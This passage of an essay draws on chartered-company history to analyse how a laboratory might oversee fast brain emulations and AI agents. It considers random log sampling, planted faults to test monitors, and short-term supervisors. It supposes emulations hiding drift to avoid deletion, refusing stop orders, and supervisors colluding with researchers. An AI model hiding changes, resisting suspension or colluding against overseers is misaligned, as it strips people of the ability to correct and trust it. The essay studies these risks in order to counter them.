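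Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could consent, though consent seems the most natural reply. The company would need her agreement before it had made her able to agree, and it deceives her too thoroughly for her consent to be informed. Her mind also changes so much that agreement at one stage doesn't guarantee agreement later.

A laboratory that scans a single adult volunteer is better placed, since it can tell her the truth and ask for her consent before the scan. It still can't tell her what fifty years in a virtual office would be like, and her emulation, like one of Shulman's copies, may later withdraw that consent. Ignoring the withdrawal would make the original consent worth very little to the emulation. But if the laboratory always honored a withdrawal, an emulation that had drifted could refuse to be stopped.

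Some philosophers have suggested building minds that welcome their treatment. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft whose deepest wish is to dive into the sun and send back what it learns. They reply that Emma's makers couldn't give her such values from the start, and would have to instill them through the same training they are trying to justify. They also think she should be free to reconsider her values. An emulation of a real researcher already has its own values, and a laboratory that rewrote them would no longer have the person it chose.

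Whether the volunteer's consent counts depends partly on whether the emulation is her. If it is a new person, her consent carries far less weight, because she agreed to the risks on someone else's behalf, as a parent might, rather than for herself.

Views of personal identity also affect how bad deletion is. Shulman's comparison of a reset to forgetting an evening is less reassuring when the saved copy is old. If a laboratory scanned a woman at forty and reset her emulation after fifty subjective years, it would erase more than half of the life she remembered. Anyone who believes each running copy is a separate person will regard even a monthly reset as a killing.

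The laboratory would have to act without knowing which view is right, or even whether the emulation has any experience. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter at least about as much as a human's. Even at 1 percent, they argue, her treatment would need a justification, given how many copies there are and how long they live. They extend the argument to advanced AI systems that show plausible signs of consciousness, though people disagree much more about those systems.

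Treating an emulation well could also make recall work better. If it expects its principals to delete it when they find it has changed, it has a strong reason to hide the change. It has less to lose by reporting the change if it expects a short suspension, a hearing at human speed and some kind of life afterwards. That life would be expensive on djbinder's hardware, and the laboratory would have to pay for it even if the emulation's work turned out to be worthless.

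## Historical remedies and the conditions they need

Besides using pay and recall, companies and crowns tried to control people overseas by hiring from places they trusted, demanding oaths and guarantors, dividing power, requiring written records and sending inspectors. Each remedy depended on some condition, such as a low death rate or a court that could act in time, which may not hold for a fast mind.

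### Orkneymen on Hudson Bay

The Hudson's Bay Company hired many of its men in the Orkney Islands, north of Scotland, where its ships made their last stop before the Atlantic. The islands provided a reliable supply of able and cheap labor, according to *Masters and Servants*, a book review from Canada's History. War with France had helped turn the company toward the north. *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* notes that the navy's press gangs had made men scarce in London, and that the northern route was safer than the Channel. Stephen's *Masters and servants* finds that the company's personnel practices generally grew out of experiments and expedients rather than a policy.

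Hiring neighbors could help the company control them, whatever its reason for doing so. A newcomer would learn the post's habits from men he already understood, and a man who behaved badly might have to explain himself at home. The company also ran each post as a household under a master, the arrangement its men knew from Britain. Bradford (2023) adds in *A Corporate Christianity* that the company built its own form of Christianity.

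The Royal African Company also used contracts, high pay and bonds, but Hill reports that many of its agents in West Africa died and that almost none of the others renewed their two- or three-year contracts. If nobody renews, a third to a half of the staff is new each year, even before counting deaths. On Hudson Bay, where five-year contracts became normal after 1713, the share would have been a fifth at most. Hill argues that the turnover in Africa prevented a common culture from forming and kept long-term rewards from having much effect.

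The contrast doesn't show how much the Orkneymen contributed. The Hudson's Bay Company dealt mainly in furs from one region, while the Royal African Company faced Dutch rivals and unlicensed English traders along a huge coast. A shared background can make people loyal to each other as easily as to their employer, and men on Hudson Bay, wherever they came from, also traded privately, disobeyed orders and acted together to raise their wages.

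A laboratory could scan several people who had worked well together, but the scanned people would run too fast for their neighbors at home to keep track of their behavior. Resetting the team every subjective month would also create far more turnover than the Royal African Company ever had. The fresh copies would keep only the habits their originals had when the laboratory saved them, so the laboratory would have to build the culture first, perhaps by having the team work together at human speed for a year before saving anyone. AI agents trained in the same way can share habits, but they can also share faults.

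### Oaths, guarantors and contracts

On Christmas Eve 1718, every man at York Fort on Hudson Bay swore to defend the company's interests, obey the governor's lawful commands and never trade with the local people without orders. Each man also promised to name anyone who did. Under the oath, which Stephen (2009) prints in *Covenant Servants*, a private trader forfeited his unpaid wages and owed damages.

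Hill judges that such oaths were largely unreliable. They may still have had some use, because nobody who had sworn could claim that he didn't know the rule, and a man who wanted to trade on the side knew that everyone around him had promised to report him. But Stephen also finds that the company's servants could use the language of duty and deference to advance their own interests.

An emulation would remember an oath and might feel bound by it, as its original would, but drift could weaken the conscience on which the oath depends. If the emulation had to renew the oath every subjective year, the ceremony might soon mean very little to it. Repeating an instruction can keep an AI agent from losing track of it, as the experiments with handover notes suggest, but this works as a reminder and doesn't require the agent to feel bound by a promise.

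The Royal African Company relied more on sureties, people who promised to pay a fixed sum if an agent misbehaved. Hill reports that the sum was often as much as ten times the agent's yearly salary, that the company seldom took cash in advance, and that the sureties were usually not relatives. An agent who misbehaved risked angering the friends who had vouched for him. Requiring sureties also helped the company choose agents, because an applicant had to persuade people with money to vouch for him.

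The sureties' promise deterred misconduct less than the sum suggests. Suppose an agent earns £100 a year, his sureties have promised £1,000, and the company has a one in twenty chance of proving misconduct and collecting. The expected cost of misconduct is only £50, and the sureties would pay it rather than the agent.

Historians disagree about how well bonds worked. In *Bonding and the Agency Problem*, Carlos (1994) used the Royal African Company's archives to re-examine the poor reputation of managers at companies like it. Some historians have taken the company's bonds as a sign that joint-stock companies were efficient. But Norton notes that unlicensed traders kept operating even though the company's agents had given bonds not to help them. In 1723 the company recalled James Phipps, who ran all its trade in West Africa, partly because of allegations that he traded for himself. Earlier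 historians dismissed the allegations, but later research in two further sources casts doubt on their verdict.

Hejeebu found that bonds did little for the East India Company. The legal scholar Gabriel Rauterberg disputes this, at least for the company's first century, and gives more weight to detailed contracts that the company could enforce in court.

An emulation's family could act as its sureties, but it would be unfair to make a child pay for what a copy of her father did, and after several decades the copy might not care whether she had to. Sureties also help people choose a delegate, and that benefit is easier to keep. A firm that supplies an emulation or an AI agent could put up money that it would lose if the delegate caused harm. The delegate would lose nothing, but the firm would have a reason to test it properly.

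A contract from Hudson Bay shows how detailed a company's demands could be. In 1776 John Agnew, a surgeon of about 19, agreed to serve for three years at £40 a year. He promised to obey his superiors, defend the company's property, stay with his ship, avoid private trade and report anyone who practiced it. For any breach he would lose his unpaid wages and owe £80, two years' pay, on top of damages. The company needed a court to collect the £80 but not to keep the wages.

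Distance made even simple contract terms hard to enforce. When a man signed his contract in Britain, the company kept it in London, so its managers overseas often didn't know when his service ended. John Nixon complained in 1682 that his men "pretend their tymes are out" and that he had no way to check. Forty years later another manager, Joseph Myatt, asked London for the contracts because some of his men were whispering that they could go home whenever they pleased.

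Courts would be of little use against a fast mind. Even if a court accepted an emulation as a party, a one-year lawsuit would last a thousand years for an emulation that kept running at 1,000 times human speed. The laboratory could suspend the emulation without going to court. The emulation needs an enforceable contract more than the laboratory does, because the laboratory may have promised it a hearing or a retirement and could break that promise. An independent trustee could hold the money for the emulation's retirement, which would make the promise easier to believe but wouldn't otherwise restrain the emulation.

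### Governors and their assemblies

The English crown had too few officials to watch its governors in America. Gailmard argues in *Agents of Empire* that it therefore gave each colony a legislature independent of the governor, either an appointed council or an elected assembly. The legislature shared the power to tax and make laws, so a governor who wanted to enrich himself needed the consent of people who would bear the cost. Many assemblies later paid the governor's salary and could withhold it until he approved their laws.

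The assemblies did restrain governors, but the strength that let them do so also let them resist the crown. When the crown later tried to tighten its control, it had to contend with planters and merchants who had grown powerful under the old arrangements. The royal officials it sent created new agency problems. Gailmard distinguishes the crown's formal power, which remained large, from its real power, which was smaller.

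A laboratory could divide authority by letting one team of emulations propose research and another decide which projects get computing time. This would work only if the teams had different interests, for example because the reviewers earned credit for finding mistakes. Two teams copied from the same person might agree too easily. Even teams with different interests could settle on an arrangement that suited them both and left the laboratory out. The English colonies became independent 169 years after the founding of Jamestown. At 1,000 times human speed, the two teams would live through that many years in about two months.

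However, a laboratory that owns the computers has an advantage over the crown because it can change its teams' powers whenever it likes. The crown had granted the colonies their institutions in charters that English courts could enforce against it. The laboratory would be wise to make any changes while it can still manage without the teams' work.

### Records and searches

Principals also demanded written records. John Stuart Mill, who worked in the East India Company's London office, told a House of Lords committee in 1852 that the company's officials governed India entirely in writing. He considered this a great safeguard. An official who has to write down his reasons knows that a stranger may later read them.

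A dishonest agent can also falsify his records, so it helps if someone with different interests keeps part of them. The Royal African Company knew that a captain could report a living captive dead and then sell that person for his own profit. It therefore required the ship's surgeon to certify each death and give the certificate to its agents in the West Indies, and it paid his bonus only if he did. When a ship traded away from the company's forts, the captain usually had to record every transaction in a "barter book," but the company had less protection because there was no second record-keeper.

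Software can record everything an emulation writes, reads and sends, whether or not it cooperates. In that respect, its log would be better than the barter book. The log would also be far too long to read, but the laboratory could choose parts of it at random. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed does 24,000 hours of work a day. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, one reviewer can check 80 of those hours, or one in 300. The chance of choosing at least one hour that contains misconduct is:

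chance of a hit = 1 − (299/300)ⁿ

where n is the number of hours that contain it. If misconduct appears in 300 of the day's hours, the chance is 63 percent. If it appears in only 30, the chance is about 10 percent. Someone would still have to recognize what they were reading, but the emulation couldn't know in advance which hours to keep clean.

Hill reports that the Hudson's Bay Company also inspected all cargo entering or leaving the bay, to make it harder for private traders to get goods in and furs out. Such checks are easier on a computer than along a coastline, because principals who control every connection can stop anything before it leaves. They could block stolen files, money transfers and unapproved messages. But nobody can tell whether a safety design contains a deliberate flaw as quickly as an inspector could tell good fur from bad.

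### Permission to refuse

A Spanish official who thought a royal order unjust or mistaken could reply, "I obey but do not comply." He acknowledged the king's authority, left the order unenforced and wrote home to explain why. The king could then change the order or insist on it.

In 1542 the Spanish crown issued the New Laws, which restricted settlers' rights to the labor and tribute of Indian villages and barred settlers from passing these rights on to their heirs. Francisco Tello de Sandoval, the royal inspector who brought the laws to Mexico, suspended the most unpopular provisions when the settlers protested, and in 1545 the crown repealed the rule on inheritance. In Peru, the viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela insisted on enforcing the laws. The settlers rebelled and killed him in battle in 1546.

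The refusal probably saved the crown from a second revolt, but it also served the settlers at the expense of the people the laws would have protected, who had much less chance to persuade the inspector. A principal who allows refusals therefore has to ask who benefits from each one.

A laboratory could safely adopt a narrow version of this rule. An emulation that thought a test useless could skip it and explain why, but it wouldn't be allowed to spend the time on a project of its own. It also wouldn't be allowed to refuse an order to stop, because an emulation that had drifted would then have permission to carry on. The laboratory could suspend the emulation while considering its reasons, whereas a Spanish official had to govern for months without an answer.

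AI agents could follow the same rule. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) sets out a theory of AI assistants that act under a standing mandate, an authorization that the principal can revoke. The theory counts asking, waiting and deliberately doing nothing as choices the assistant must make, and requires a record of them. The paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how well real assistants would choose.

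The volume of refusals could be a problem. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed that refused one order every subjective week would send about 143 explanations a day. If the laboratory paused the emulation to consider each one, the emulation would get very little done. Someone faster would have to judge most of them.

### Inspectors who can keep up

The Royal African Company used people who were already traveling as inspectors. In 1698 Parliament opened the African trade to any English merchant who paid a 10 percent duty. The factors who ran the company's forts could now sell to many more outsiders, and every such sale also helped a competitor. The company now told the captains of visiting slave ships, whom the factors had previously supervised, to watch the factors.

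A captain had some qualities of a good inspector, because he came from England, owed the factor nothing and soon left. But he was a hired man who had given no bond and had his own ways to cheat, so he and the factor could profit by protecting each other. The company's instructions show that it reacted quickly, but not how many captains reported honestly. The company had almost given up the slave trade by the early 1730s.

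An inspector who lives at human speed could not keep up with an emulation running at 1,000 times that speed. During an hour's inspection, the emulation would have 42 days of its own time to hide any problems. The modern equivalent would be a supervisor that runs as fast as the delegate. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, it could check all the work of ten delegates. It could also think about a question for an hour of its own time and answer in 3.6 seconds.

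Hanson expects emulations to have bosses who usually run faster than their workers. A faster boss has more time to think about each decision and can follow more people's work. This could suit a laboratory too, although the hardware djbinder describes couldn't run a boss at much more than five times human speed.

### Who supervises the supervisor?

A fast supervisor is itself a delegate, and it spends as many subjective years away from the laboratory as the researchers do. The researchers are the only ones who live at its pace, so it may come to care more about their approval than the laboratory's. Any further supervisor added to watch the first would have the same problem.

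The Royal African Company had the same double role, answering to the crown while supervising its own men in Africa. Norton notes that the East India Company reduced the threat from unlicensed traders by bringing some private trade into its own system, and that the Royal African Company never managed anything similar. A supervisor that has to keep impressing the laboratory might likewise push its researchers toward results that look good in a report.

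Short terms would limit how far any supervisor could drift. The laboratory could start each one from a saved copy, let it work for a subjective month, which takes 44 minutes, and then replace it. The laboratory would receive about 33 reports a day, which one person could read if each were a page long. A supervisor couldn't master five years of research in a month, but it could check whether the researchers had broken a rule, hidden a failed test or misreported a result. Suspending or deleting so many supervisors would raise the same moral objections as doing it to the researchers.

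The laboratory could also use supervisors at intermediate speeds, for example at 10 and 100 times human speed. If each took an hour of its own time to answer, the mind it supervised would wait only ten hours. After a real week, the slower supervisor would have lived ten weeks and the faster one 1.9 years, so both would have spent far less time away than the researcher. But a warning would have to pass through both supervisors as well as the laboratory's staff. If the two supervisors and the staff each had an independent 90 percent chance of recognizing the problem and acting on it, the warning would succeed 73 percent of the time.

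Supervisors of different origin would help when copies drift together. If the researchers are copies of one person, the supervisor could be an emulation of someone else or an AI system from another developer. It might misunderstand the researchers more often, and it would raise some false alarms. It should also gain nothing if the project continues; otherwise, it may want the researchers to carry on as much as they do.

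None of this shows whether the supervisor is still reviewing work carefully. To find out, the laboratory's staff could plant faults in the work it reviews. If it caught all 30 planted faults, they could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about one in ten faults of that kind. The East India Company couldn't have invented a dishonest merchant in Surat to see whether its chief there would report him. However, a supervisor that had drifted might still catch the planted faults while ignoring a kind that nobody had thought to plant.

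The regress of supervisors checking other supervisors stops where people can check something themselves quickly enough. For example, they can read a page, count missed faults or confirm that a supervisor has ended its term. If the only way to judge a supervisor is to understand fifty years of research, adding more supervisors won't help.

### Does agency economics apply?

Much of the case for these remedies comes from decades of economists' work on principals and agents. Economists define an agency rent as what an agent gains from its position beyond the least it would have accepted. If a servant would take a post for £100 but the company must pay him £130 to keep him honest, the rent is £30.

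Hanson argues that this literature does not support the fear that people will lose enormous amounts to AI agents as those agents become more capable. Many of its models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in those models are not huge. He adds that in human experience, cleverer agents don't seem to be worse agents. A twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to run a kingdom is not obviously worse off with abler advisers.

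Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a future in which people gradually lose influence to AI systems. Christiano replied that the principal in the models is usually perfectly rational too, and that a gap in ability would work much like a gap in information. He also changed the example so that a neighboring king gets much cleverer advisers, and the child may then have to leave more and more decisions to its own advisers to keep up.

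Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who examined the literature with help from several economists, concluded that it offers little evidence either way. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and use the resulting influence later, which a model of rents doesn't cover. In the other scenario they considered, an AI system accidentally does something catastrophic that its makers never knew it could do. Most models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action available to the agent, so a principal who expects to lose by hiring can decline.

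Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal is less capable than the agent and found only two. The results of agency models depend heavily on small details, so they carry over poorly to new cases. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, an assumption that may fail if AI systems become too powerful for courts and police to restrain. But Carlier and Davidson thought that contracts would probably hold while AI systems were about as capable as people, and that people would stop using systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement.

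Hanson objected to the argument about unknown actions because ordinary employers also fail to foresee what their agents can do. If this caused large losses, he argued, economists would have had good reason to model it, and anyone who thinks AI is different should produce the model. Carlier and Davidson answered that such a model would teach us little. If it assumes that the agent has a disastrous option the principal doesn't know about, and that the agent wants to use it, disaster follows immediately, so the uncertainty is about whether the assumption is true.

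The history partly supports Hanson. The East India Company lost money to its servants' private trade for generations and still became immensely powerful. But it could dismiss those servants and knew most of the ways they might cheat. In Manchuria, by contrast, Japan's Cabinet couldn't make the army obey, and the losses were large.

A fast emulation might satisfy the disputed assumption that agreements can be enforced better than a company servant did, since a laboratory that can suspend its emulation hardly needs a court. But it might satisfy the assumption that the principal knows the agent's options much worse, since after fifty subjective years of research it may have options that nobody at the laboratory has imagined. Hanson's argument is therefore more reassuring about a delegate that cheats in familiar ways than about one that has discovered new ways to cheat.

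Another problem, which neither side discussed much, is drift, in which an agent's preferences change after the principal has set the terms. In a standard agency model, the agent's preferences are fixed, and the principal chooses terms that make good use of them. Ferreira warns that a capable AI agent can get each step right and still drift outside what its principal authorized, as some agents did in the investment experiments. A reward that suits an agent at first may mean nothing to it later. Remedies that still work after the agent's aims have changed, such as searches and the power to suspend it, are therefore more valuable than the standard models imply.

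### Which remedies carry over

| Remedy | Condition it relied on | Verdict | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring from one community and building a shared culture | Low turnover, and neighbors whose opinion matters | Transfers if changed | The team must form good habits before the laboratory saves its copies |
| Oaths | A lasting sense of duty | Transfers to emulations, but does not transfer to AI agents | Oaths were weak even for people, and drift can erode the sense of duty |
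| Sureties | Guarantors with money to lose | Transfers if changed | The supplier puts up the money and so has a reason to test the delegate |
| Detailed contracts enforced in court | A court that can act in time | Does not transfer | Lawsuits are far too slow, and suspension is quicker |
| Divided authority | Groups with different interests | Transfers if changed | The groups need different origins, and the laboratory must keep the power to reorganize them |
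| Written records | Honest record-keepers, and readers with enough time | Transfers if changed | Software keeps the log, and people read random parts of it |
| Searching what enters and leaves | Few routes, and goods that inspectors can recognize | Transfers | It can stop files and messages, but may miss a flawed idea |
| Permission to refuse | A delegate that reports its refusal, and a principal who then decides | Transfers | It must never cover an order to stop |
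| Traveling inspectors | Enough time to understand the work, and loyalty to whoever sent them | Transfers if changed | They must run at or near the delegate's speed, serve short terms, come from a different origin and face hidden tests |
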